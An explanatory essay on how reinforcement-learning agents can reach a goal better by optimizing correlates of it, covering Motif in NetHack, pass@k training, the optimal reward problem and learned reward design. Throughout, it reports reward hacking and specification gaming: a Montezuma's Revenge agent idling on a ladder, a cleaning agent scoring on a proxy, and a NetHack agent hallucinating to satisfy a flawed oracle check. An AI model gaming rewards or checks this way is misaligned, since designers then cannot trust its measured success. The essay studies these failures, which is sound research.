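# When learning agents reach a goal better by optimizing its correlates than the goal itself

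## Goals, rewards and correlates

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward. Its designers usually choose a reward that measures what they want, but sometimes a different reward works better. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game scored in points. Agents rewarded only for events that a language model preferred scored more points than agents rewarded for points. How can training on something that tends to accompany a goal bring an agent closer to that goal than training on the goal itself, and when does it do harm?

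An agent with unlimited experience and computation could find the rule that collects the most points by maximizing points, so an indirect reward could at best do equally well. Any advantage of an indirect reward therefore has to come from the process of learning. Actual agents see a small part of their world and change their behaviour in small steps from wherever they start, and the reward shapes those steps.

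In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described an older form of this idea that applies to people. His "fundamental paradox of Hedonism" is that the impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim when it is too dominant, and he concluded that a rational pleasure-seeker should to some extent put pleasure out of sight. With a learning agent, nobody has to put the real goal out of sight, because the designer keeps it in view while choosing the indirect aim, and the agent may never have had the real goal.

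### How reinforcement learning works

At each time step $t$ the agent receives a description of its situation, the state $s_t$, and picks an action $a_t$. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward $r_{t+1}$. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the component that computes the reward a critic rather than a teacher, because it only scores what the agent did and doesn't indicate what the agent should have done. In a game like NetHack the agent sees only part of the state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next fragment of text.

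The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Learning aims at a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, can shrink distant rewards drastically. One NetHack task gives a reward of 50 for finding a particular character deep in the dungeon, and nothing otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that reward adds only about 0.33 to the return of an agent 500 steps away from it.

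A common family of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network that computes the policy. The update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in which to move the parameters so that action $a_t$ becomes more probable. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better than expected things went after that action. If it is positive the action becomes more likely, if negative less likely, and its size scales the step.

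*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method in which a language model writes a group of answers to one question and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of 32 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 32 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if some of the answers were nearly right.

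A reward based directly on the goal, such as 1 for solving the task and 0 for anything else, is easy to write and perfectly accurate. The usual problem is that it provides "zero gradients almost everywhere" (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024, *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*), so an agent that never succeeds by chance gets no signal about how to improve.

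### The goal, the reward and what the agent learns to pursue

People often use the word "goal" for three different things. The designer's goal is what the people who build the agent want from it. The training reward is the number that the learning algorithm is designed to increase. The trained agent may also have an apparent goal of its own, meaning that it behaves in new situations as if it were pursuing something.

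*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses $r^*$ for a reward function that represents the designer's preferences and $\hat r$ for the proxy that the agent actually optimizes, on the grounds that real preferences are too complex to specify exactly. A proxy, or correlate, is a measurable quantity that tends to rise with the goal but is not identical to it. A direct objective is a training signal that scores the goal itself. An indirect objective scores a correlate, either alone or together with the goal. These labels depend on what one takes the goal to be. In the NetHack experiment, the goal was the points score, but Klissarov and colleagues remark that the score need not match what a person would consider good play.

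A designer can sometimes write the goal down directly as a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles over them. It proves that a reward computed from the latest experience, together with a discount, can represent such a ranking exactly when the ranking satisfies five axioms. An ordinary-looking goal, such as maximizing one quantity while keeping the average of another above a limit, can violate two of them. When a faithful reward exists, the theorem guarantees that better policies get higher expected returns. It does not address how quickly a learner finds those policies, which can differ enormously between two rewards that agree on the best policy.

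An agent can earn a high training reward without achieving the designer's goal. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulated cleaning agent trained for 500 episodes on a proxy reward alone. The final policy earned a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must cross a ladder to fetch a key. A learned reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, which is a good sign of progress. But the agent could collect that reward repeatedly, whereas finishing the level ended the game, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

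Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its training reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, the designer's goal. Reward hacking is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure.

An agent's goal can also differ from the training reward, even when the reward is correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes an environment in which a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese that normally sits on a dish. On test levels where the cheese and dish were apart, trained policies could still go to the dish, which had never been rewarded. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, in which the agent does well by $\hat r$ and badly by $r^*$, from goal misgeneralization, in which the deployed agent pursues something at odds with what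 the training objective encoded. A trained model may also be reward-seeking, meaning that it aims for whatever it predicts its grader will score highly.

The mouse's "aim" is a summary of where it goes when the cheese and the dish are in different places, so an agent can have an aim in this sense without representing a goal internally. The designer chooses only the training reward, and a high reward during training doesn't show which of several possible aims the policy has learned.

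### Four ways of being indirect

A designer who decides against rewarding the goal alone has roughly four options.

- Replace the reward. The agent never receives the direct objective and trains only on the correlate. The NetHack agents in the opening example worked this way.
- Add a bonus. The agent trains on $\bar r = r + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}$, where $r$ is the direct reward, $r^{\text{int}}$ is a second reward and $\beta$ sets its weight. Often $r^{\text{int}}$ is an intrinsic reward, one computed from the agent's own experience or predictions rather than from success at the task, such as a payment for reaching unfamiliar places.
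- Add an auxiliary loss. The reward stays as it was, but the network also has to perform an extra prediction task, for instance guessing the next screen of a game. The algorithm minimizes $L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$, in the hope that features useful for prediction will also be useful for acting.
- Change which candidates a search keeps. Some methods produce many candidate policies, discard most of them and build the next batch from the survivors. Ordinarily the highest scorers survive. An indirect search keeps candidates for another quality, for example that they behave unlike anything found so far.

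These methods carry different risks. Replacing the reward or adding a bonus can change which policy the training signal ranks highest, and the ladder example shows what may follow. An auxiliary loss doesn't change how the reward ranks policies, but it can use up the network's capacity on features irrelevant to the task. A search that keeps unusual candidates can use its whole budget on useless novelty, but its designer can still choose the final candidate by how well it meets the goal.

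### What a fair comparison requires

Testing whether an indirect objective beats a direct one means comparing two training runs, one on each objective. The comparison is meaningful only if the experimenter judges both runs by the designer's goal and gives them the same data, the same computation and equally careful tuning.

An agent should be judged by the goal, but during training its designer sees progress on the proxy. In the cleaning experiment, two agents reached a proxy reward of exactly 23, but the first had a true reward near zero, while the second, trained with an added constraint, had a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4. The comparison is not quite equal, because the second agent trained for 800 episodes and the first for 500, although the first agent's true reward had stayed flat throughout. Barto describes a design from studies of artificial evolution that separates learning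 from evaluation more cleanly, in which agents learn from one reward function while the experimenter evaluates them by a separate "fitness function".

Equal data is a harder condition to meet, and the NetHack comparison did not meet it. The language model gave its preferences over game messages from agents that had already trained on the points score. Zheng and colleagues count this earlier data as an extra billion game steps, in a comparison where every agent then trained for two billion. They built a system that avoids the need for it by collecting the language model's judgements while the agent plays. This system matched the original method on all but one of their tasks, and on tasks with rare rewards it did far better than agents trained on the task reward alone, so the extra data does not explain the whole advantage. But those agents received the task reward plus a bonus. When Zheng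 and colleagues removed the task reward entirely, they measured experience level, dungeon depth, gold and places explored, not points, so they did not retest the finding that opened this section. The language model also adds knowledge of NetHack from its own training, which the points-only agent cannot obtain.

Agents can be tuned equally and still have different settings. Zheng and colleagues used a bonus weight of 0.1 for one version of their method on the points task and 0.4 on the others. A direct agent has no bonus weight to tune, and every extra setting that an experimenter chooses by looking at final performance leaks some information about the goal into the "indirect" method. Giving both agents the same setting can also favour one by accident, as happens with learning rates when two rewards produce advantages of different typical sizes.

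The experiment of Chen and colleagues comes closer to a matched pair. Suppose the designer wants a model to answer puzzles correctly at the first attempt, a measure known as pass@1. The direct objective rewards each correct answer. The indirect one, pass@k, rewards a group of $k$ answers if at least one of them is right, so that wrong answers can share in the credit. Both use the same checker. These are the first-attempt scores, in per cent, on a collection of puzzles called Enigmata, for a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion:

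| Model | Before training | Pass@1 reward | Pass@k reward | Pass@k, then pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 | 12.9 | 17.9 | 30.8 |
| 32B | 10.9 | 45.2 | 44.5 | 46.8 |

The small model scores higher on the direct reward's own measure when trained with the indirect reward. The large model scores very slightly lower, but the gap is too small to mean much. Results on the "Crypto" puzzles hint at why the models differ. Pass@1 training brought the large model to 95.8 but the small one only to 1.2, whereas pass@k training followed by pass@1 training brought the small model to 96.9. It looks as though the small model could represent a good policy all along, but training on the direct reward didn't find it. That is what we would expect if the indirect reward helps by getting a learner unstuck.

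Chen and colleagues also tested whether any loosening of the reward would bring the same benefit. They flipped the reward on 10, 30 or 50 per cent of wrong answers, and performance got worse as the share rose. The benefit therefore depends on the particular structure of the pass@k reward rather than on inaccuracy as such.

Even this comparison may not hold the amount of training equal. The paper's introduction describes pass@k training as a continuation for a model that has already had pass@1 training, but its tables present the two as alternatives applied to the same starting model. If the introduction is right, the winning model had more training. The two-stage schedule in the last column may have the same problem, and should be compared with pass@1 training for the same total number of steps.

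The small model's result also doesn't carry over everywhere. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) collects cases in which optimizing pass@k raised the chance of at least one success in several attempts but lowered the chance of success on the first. The indirect objective in those cases was worse for a designer whose users see only one answer.

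## Rewards chosen to suit a limited agent

In the puzzle experiment, the indirect reward helped the 7-billion-parameter model but made almost no difference to the 32-billion one. Around 2010, a group based mainly at the University of Michigan had proposed a general explanation for this sort of result. They argued that a good training reward compensates for something the agent can't do, such as planning far ahead or remembering where it has already looked, so an agent without that limitation wouldn't need the compensation.

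### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as one more design choice, like a learning rate. The designer fixes an agent $A$, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of rewards that the agent could use, and a distribution $P$ of environments in which it should do well. Running the agent with reward $r$ in environment $M$ produces a history $h$, which contains everything the agent observes and does in its lifetime. A fitness function $F$ scores that history by the designer's goal. The optimal reward is then

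$$r_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

For each candidate reward $r$, the designer runs the agent for a whole lifetime with that reward, scores the lifetime by their own goal, and averages the scores over many lifetimes and environments. The designer then keeps the reward with the highest average. The agent only ever receives $r$.

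The set $\mathcal{R}$ always includes the direct objective, which rewards the agent only for fitness, so by definition the optimal reward does at least as well as the direct one for every agent. Whether another reward does strictly better is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between agents because the expectation depends on $A$.

Singh and colleagues first tried this in a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of its corners. Closed boxes always hold food, and open ones are empty. To eat, the agent must open a closed box and take the food on the next step, while the box is half open. Fitness is the number of meals. The researchers tested 54,000 rewards, each a table of values that depended on whether the agent had just eaten and on the state of the two boxes. They tuned every reward equally, including the direct ones, by using the best learning rate and exploration rate from a coarse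 grid of settings.

The best reward function rewarded eating but also favoured having a box half open, which in effect rewarded opening boxes. An agent with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. With the best direct reward, the agent mostly loitered beside one box and waited for it to close. Opening boxes was a useful correlate of eating only up to a point. Some of the other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents ate less because they didn't stop for the food.

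The best direct rewards gave the agent a small penalty, such as 0.005, for every hungry step instead of a reward of zero. The penalty doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it makes the agent explore more. The agent's value estimates start near zero, so each hungry step lowers the estimate for the action just taken and makes untried actions look better by comparison.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) explain more precisely what a result like this can show. They separate the agent's reward from its other settings, such as planning depth or memory, and define six agents.

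| | Settings the designer happens to favour | Best settings the designer can afford | Best settings with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | A | B | C |
| Best available reward | D | E | F |

"Best" always means best by the designer's goal. Each move to the right or down enlarges the set of options, so performance can only stay the same or rise:

$$A \preceq B \preceq C \preceq F, \qquad A \preceq D \preceq E \preceq F, \qquad B \preceq E.$$

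They claim that in many environments $B \prec E \preceq C$, meaning that a better reward recovers some of the performance lost to the agent's limits. But searching every setting within those limits is intractable, so the experiments compare A with D, which differ only in reward. If D does better, the designer might still have gained as much by improving the settings instead.

### The foraging experiments

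A simulated bird lives in a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors with walls between them. A worm sits at the right end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors and stays there until the bird finds it. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms per step as possible.

The bird learns a model of this world by counting. If it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ on $n$ occasions and landed in $s'$ on $k$ of them, it estimates the probability of that outcome as $k/n$. To choose an action, it looks $d$ steps ahead in the model and takes the action with the highest expected reward over those steps, picking at random among ties.

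In the first experiment, the bird can see the worm but can plan only a few steps ahead. The grid never requires more than 8 steps of look-ahead. If the bird looks 3 steps ahead and the worm is 6 steps away, every plan it considers earns zero under the designer's reward. All the actions tie, so the bird wanders at random until it comes within range.

Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a second source of reward, which they call recency:

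$$r(s,a) = w_{\text{eat}}\,\phi_{\text{eat}}(s) + w_{\text{rec}}\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right).$$

Here $\phi_{\text{eat}}$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. Repeating an action immediately in the same state earns nothing from the second term. An action the bird last took in that state 10 steps ago earns 0.9 of the full bonus, and one it last took 100 steps ago earns 0.99. The bonus leads the bird to favor actions it hasn't taken recently, so it explores the corridors systematically instead of dithering.

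They chose the two weights separately for each planning depth and measured performance over 200,000 steps. The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where a bird can't plan and acts at random whatever its reward, or at depth 8, where the designer's own reward already produced optimal behaviour. At depths in between, it helped a great deal. At some depths, a bird with the chosen reward did at least as well as one with the designer's reward that looked two steps further ahead. Sorg's (2011) doctoral thesis on the same work, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, plots the gain against depth and shows it rising to a peak at intermediate depths, then falling back to zero.

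The bird now has unlimited look-ahead in the second experiment, but it can no longer see the worm unless it is standing on it. It also treats what it currently sees as everything there is to know, so it can't take account of the corridors it has just checked.

| Bird | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded (keeps track of the places it has checked) | 0.1153 |

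The bird that maximizes worms eats fewer than two in 200,000 steps, while a bird that moves at random eats about 700 times as many. In the same environment, Singh and colleagues counted 1.09 worms for the worm-maximizing bird in a lifetime of 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for random action and 408.7 for the best reward. The last figure implies a lower rate than 0.0745 per step, although the reward weights are identical, perhaps because the learning period takes up more of a shorter run. Since twenty times as many steps produce less than one extra worm, the worm-maximizing bird evidently eats once or twice and then gets stuck permanently.

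The counts explain why. Suppose the bird finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. In its model, stepping into this square now has some chance of revealing a worm, stepping into any other square has none, and untried actions change nothing. So the best plan under the model is to step out of the square and back in. But the next worm is in a different corridor, and no worm can return to the top corridor until the bird eats that worm, so every attempt fails. Each failure lowers the estimated chance of food, to one in three, then one in four, but never to zero, so the bird keeps trying because every other plan still looks worse. Singh and colleagues describe the model as "hallucinating" food at places where the agent has found it before.

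More planning wouldn't help this bird, because its look-ahead is already unlimited. It maximizes the designer's reward, but according to a faulty model. A bird that moves at random has the same model but ignores it and keeps moving.

The best reward the search found put a weight of 0.989 on recency and only 0.147 on eating. According to Sorg, the recency weight is so much larger because the bonus has to outweigh the model's false predictions of nearby food as well as encourage exploration. Eating still needs some weight, or the bird would leave a worm uneaten while standing on it.

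Potential-based shaping is a standard way to add hints to a reward without changing how policies rank. The designer assigns each state a score $\Phi(s)$ for how promising it looks and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at every step. Summed over a long run with discounting, these additions cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy. Preserving the ranking makes shaping safer, but it also means shaping can't help the bird, because, as Singh and colleagues point out, the bird's problem is the policy that its model ranks first. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves a related limitation for policy-gradient methods, where shaping leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

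A reward that compensates for a fault in the agent should also work in other environments where the same fault matters. Sorg and colleagues tested this with a bird whose model couldn't represent certain places correctly. In one grid, the direct route to the worm ran through a dark room whose two squares looked identical. With the designer's reward, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.0138 worms per step. A reward that penalized the bird for visiting places where its predictions failed raised this to 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 achieved by taking the best route around the room.

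Sorg and colleagues then moved the bird to a grid with a strong fan in place of the dark room, which upset its predictions in a different way. The bird scored 0.0335 with the designer's reward, 0.0782 with the reward tuned for the dark room, used without adjustment, and only slightly more, 0.0806, with one tuned for the fan. Two small grids are limited evidence, and the researchers call the result preliminary, but it fits the idea that the reward was matched to the bird's limitations rather than to one particular map.

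### What happens as agents become more capable

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit disappears for an unbounded agent. They write that E and F perform equally, but the reason they give is that an unbounded agent can already maximize the designer's own reward, which is an argument about C and F. Sorg's thesis makes the claim about C and F and concludes that reward design offers no gain for an unbounded agent.

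Taken literally, this is close to a tautology, as it was for the agent with unlimited experience and computation in the first section. The more substantial prediction is that the opportunity to benefit shrinks as agents approach that ideal. The foraging results support this near the top of the ability range, but they also show that the benefit can grow with ability first, since the bird with no look-ahead gained nothing and the one with some look-ahead gained a lot. The two puzzle models would fit the later decline, but two models are too few to establish the overall pattern.

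Whether an agent is limited also depends on the task. Looking eight steps ahead is as good as looking infinitely far ahead in a nine-square grid, but it helps very little in NetHack. People tend to give more capable systems harder tasks, and Sorg remarks that the real world is too large to model or learn exactly. So there is no good reason to expect indirect rewards to become useless as AI improves. The tasks they help with will probably change, and a reward that helped an older model on a given task may not help a newer one.

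A reward chosen for a limited agent may also do harm if the agent outgrows it. The conjecture doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the designer chooses a new reward for each agent. Another experiment by Sorg and colleagues shows how the harm could arise. In Acrobot, a standard control problem, a two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint and has a motor only at its middle joint. The designer wants the arm to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible, and the usual reward is −1 for every step taken. The best reward in the experiment was roughly $-0.1 + h$, where $h$ is the height of the tip on a scale from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5. It beat the usual reward at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

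A controller skilled enough to keep the tip's average height above 0.1 without ever crossing the line would collect a positive reward for as long as it avoided finishing. This agent's discount factor was 1, so the controller would have no reason to hurry, and its best policy would be never to finish. The physics of the arm may or may not permit this, but the reward doesn't discourage it. The Montezuma's Revenge example has the same fault. The limited learners in the Acrobot experiment benefited from the reward partly because they weren't good enough to exploit it.

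The framework also assumes, as Sorg acknowledges, that the designer knows the goal and can score any history by it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* starts from the opposite premise. If that premise is right, nobody can build agent C, because the reward in the top row of the table doesn't exist. A more capable agent would then be better at optimizing a proxy, and designers couldn't follow the advice to return to the direct reward once agents are good enough.

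### Planning for a shorter future than the one that matters

The discount factor is part of what an agent maximizes, so changing it changes the agent's goal. The foraging birds planned with a discount factor of 0.99 although the designer cared about the undiscounted average, and Sorg notes that this was itself a case of giving an agent a different goal. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when an agent plans with a model estimated from data, planning over a shorter horizon can produce a better policy, as judged by the true horizon.

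Planning with a shorter horizon increases one error and reduces another. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true discount is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.9. Total future reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 under the true discount and 10 under the agent's, so ignoring the distant future could lose the agent up to 90 in reward even if its model is perfect. But when the model's estimated probabilities are wrong, the mistakes compound along a plan. The standard worst-case bound on the resulting loss grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for a discount of 0.99 and 100 for 0.9, so the shorter horizon makes the agent far less vulnerable to a bad model.

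More data shrinks only the second error. A short horizon can therefore work better when the agent has little experience, and the best horizon lengthens towards the true one as experience accumulates. Jiang and colleagues use learning theory to explain the effect, which closely resembles overfitting. With a long horizon, many more policies could be ranked best, and when data are scarce the top-ranked policy is likely to be one that only looks good, much as a very flexible curve fits the noise in a small sample. In a later version of the paper, they add that a shorter horizon produces worse plans when the model is exact. We would expect this from the boundedness conjecture, with scarce data as the agent's limit.

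### Letting a machine find the reward

Searching for a good reward can take far more work than training the agent. The search in the box experiment ran whole lifetimes for each of 54,000 candidate rewards and scored every lifetime by the designer's goal. It therefore used far more data than an agent that lives once, so comparing the two is very unequal. The search makes sense if the reward will then be used for many agents or environments, which is why Singh and colleagues compare the search to evolution.

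Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, avoid the separate search by learning the reward while the agent learns to act. Their agent contains two networks. One is the policy, with parameters $\theta$, and the other computes a bonus $r^{\text{int}}_\eta(s,a)$, with parameters $\eta$. Write $J$ for the expected return from the game score alone and $\bar J$ for the expected return from the score plus $\beta$ times the bonus. First the policy takes a step on the combined reward, and then the algorithm works out how the bonus should have differed for that step to have raised the score more:

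$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \bar J(\theta), \qquad \nabla_\eta J(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')\; \nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

The new parameters $\theta'$ depend on $\eta$ only through the bonus. For a single action $a_t$ this gives

$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\beta \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r^{\text{int}}_\eta(s_i,a_i)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

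A larger bonus after action $a_t$ makes that action more likely in future. The algorithm increases the bonus if this change in the policy would raise the score, and reduces it if the change would lower the score. To save data, the algorithm updates both the policy and the bonus from the same episode, with a correction for the fact that the old policy produced it.

The agent with a learned bonus outscored the ordinary agent on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10 per cent (on a scale normalized to human scores) on 9 of them. But the comparison favors the learned bonus, because for each game Zheng, Oh and Singh tried six bonus weights and four values of another setting and plotted the best result, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings. Training runs vary by chance, so picking the best of many configurations would make even a useless bonus appear to help somewhat.

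Zheng, Oh and Singh's tests on five simulated walking robots are more convincing, because they did no tuning for individual robots. They also made the task harder by delivering the accumulated reward only every 20 steps. The learned bonus helped significantly on four robots and hurt on the fifth, Ant. When they trained the policy on the bonus alone, it did about as well as with the bonus and the designer's reward combined on three robots, worse on one and better on one. In those runs, the designer's reward affected the policy only by shaping the bonus.

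Gupta and colleagues use a similar two-level scheme to guard against auxiliary rewards that may be misleading. The designer supplies an auxiliary reward, and the outer level learns how much weight to give it based only on how well the agent does on the original reward. If the auxiliary reward makes the agent do worse, its weight can fall to zero. The outer level also selects for rewards that work with a small discount factor, which tend to give feedback soon after the action responsible.

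An agent's weaknesses change during training, which suggests that its reward should change too. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) presents methods for an expert to adapt the reward to the agent's current policy, and one for the agent to design its own reward during training.

Language models that write code have since made it possible to search over rewards written as ordinary programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a robot hand whose reward might combine the gripper's distance from an object, contact with the object and the object's height. The designer judges the result by how reliably the trained robot picks the object up. Earlier program searches needed a great many training runs, and the more efficient gradient methods needed either a fixed family of rewards or access to the agent's inner workings. In Eureka,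 which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model reads the environment's code and writes candidate reward functions. An agent trains on each candidate, and the language model uses the results to write the next batch.

Recent systems keep this loop but search differently. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidates in a tree. In one of its prompts, the language model is given several earlier reward functions, with their success rates and the value of each reward component during training, and is asked to write a new function that will get a higher task score than any of them. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) separates the components of a reward from their weights. Instead of training an agent for every candidate, it uses a statistical model of past results to decide which candidates to train fully.

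These programs are still solutions to the optimal reward problem, with $F$ as the measure used to choose the best one. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system, LEARN-Opt, that also derives $F$ from a description of the equipment and the task. This spares the designer from writing a measure, but it also removes the only part of the scheme that tied the result to the designer's own judgement. A mistake in the derived measure would affect both the search and the evaluation of what the search found.

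### Motif: a language model's preferences as the reward

In the NetHack experiment at the start of the first section, Klissarov and colleagues asked a language model to compare short messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens." They did not ask it to write a reward or play the game. Their system, Motif, works in three phases.

First, Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared 500,000 pairs of game screens by their messages and chose the better one or neither. Next, a small network learned to give each message a number $r_\phi$ that reproduced these choices, on the assumption that the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 is

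$$\frac{e^{r_\phi(1)}}{e^{r_\phi(1)} + e^{r_\phi(2)}}.$$

In the third phase, an agent trained on those numbers after two adjustments. Messages below the median received no reward, and the reward for any other message was divided by the cube of the number of times the agent had encountered it so far in that game. A count of two therefore reduced the reward to an eighth of its original value, and a count of three to a twenty-seventh.

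The second adjustment was essential. The language model favoured messages about armour and weapons, as a human player would, but in this version of the game the agent had no action for using them. Without the division by counts, it looped endlessly, seeking things it could never do. But the counts cannot fully explain Motif's success. Klissarov and colleagues also tested a version that gave every message the same value, leaving only the counting, and neither it nor any of their other alternatives was competitive.

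The agent that trained on the score rushed downwards, because the game awards points for new levels and the gold on them, and it met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent that trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience, lived longer and ended up with more points. Many of the most highly rated messages concern opening doors, finding hidden passages and moving boulders, which are worth nothing in themselves but tend to come before progress. The language model's general knowledge lets Motif reward the agent as soon as a door opens, so the agent doesn't have to connect opening it with a gain hundreds of steps later. The recency bonus similarly helped the short-sighted bird.

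Motif's reward was not entirely independent of the game score, because the standard prompt included an instruction for the language model to prefer agents that maximize the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". The agent still performed well without this instruction, but adding it improved the results significantly. Combining Motif's reward with the game score at similar weights produced the best scores. As Klissarov and colleagues increased the weight on the game score, performance fell to that of the agent trained on the score alone.

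On two tasks that reward the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained with the task reward never succeeded, with or without an added curiosity bonus. Motif made significant progress on both, even without the task reward. On the easiest task of this kind, reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than agents with the curiosity bonus but performed worse by the end.

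Motif's reward also removed one perverse incentive. Each player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points and stops it from taking kills that would have earned the player more. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4 per cent of games. The agent trained only on Motif's reward did so in 33.4 per cent, though the rate varied widely between runs.

The failure came on the task of finding the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Nobody had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations, but with Motif's reward and the task reward together, the agent succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. However, Klissarov and colleagues found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mould and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes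 monsters appear as other characters. It then stood peacefully beside a monster until the monster looked like the oracle, and the environment recorded a success.

The agent trained on the task reward alone never discovered this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because the two rewards caused the behaviour only when combined. The flaw was in the task reward, which checked whether something that looked like an oracle was nearby, not whether the oracle itself was. The task reward had seemed safe because agents trained on it died or wandered long before they could exploit the flaw. Adding Motif's reward made the agent competent enough to do so. Following the optimal reward problem to the letter would not have protected a designer, since a search that used this check as its fitness function would have counted the hallucinating agent as a success.

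The behaviour also depended on how the prompt was worded. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the agent went down through the dungeon to look for the oracle as intended. On the points task, the same rewording made no significant difference. They also ran the original version with a corrected check that counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still found the oracle, but less often than before.

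## Why a less accurate reward can teach faster

An agent learns from differences in reward. If all the actions it is likely to try earn almost the same amount, it learns very slowly, even when the better actions earn slightly more. It can learn faster from a cruder reward with larger differences, as long as that reward usually favours the right actions. Motif's reward for opening doors had this advantage over the NetHack score.

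### Imitating success

One simple way to train a policy is to let it attempt a task many times, keep the attempts that succeeded and train it to imitate them. Developers of language models do this when they sample many answers, throw away the wrong ones and train the model on the rest. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) works out exactly how much one round of this training improves the policy.

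Write $\pi_0$ for the policy that made the attempts, $Q(s,a)$ for its probability of eventual success after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ for its overall probability of success from $s$. By Bayes' rule, the policy that imitates the successes is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

An action that leads to success 10 per cent more often than average becomes 10 per cent more likely.

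In Russo's example, the agent chooses between two slot-machine arms that pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505. It starts by choosing each arm half the time, so it succeeds half the time. The better arm produces 50.5 per cent of the agent's successes, so after one round of imitating them, the agent picks that arm with probability 0.505. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always choosing the better arm would give 0.505, so the round closes only 1 per cent of the gap.

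Russo measures how much the choice of action matters by a quantity called action-influence. It is the standard deviation of the success probabilities across the actions that $\pi_0$ takes, divided by their average, and then squared:

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \left(\frac{\operatorname{Stdev}_{a \sim \pi_0}[Q(s,a)]}{\operatorname{E}_{a \sim \pi_0}[Q(s,a)]}\right)^2.$$

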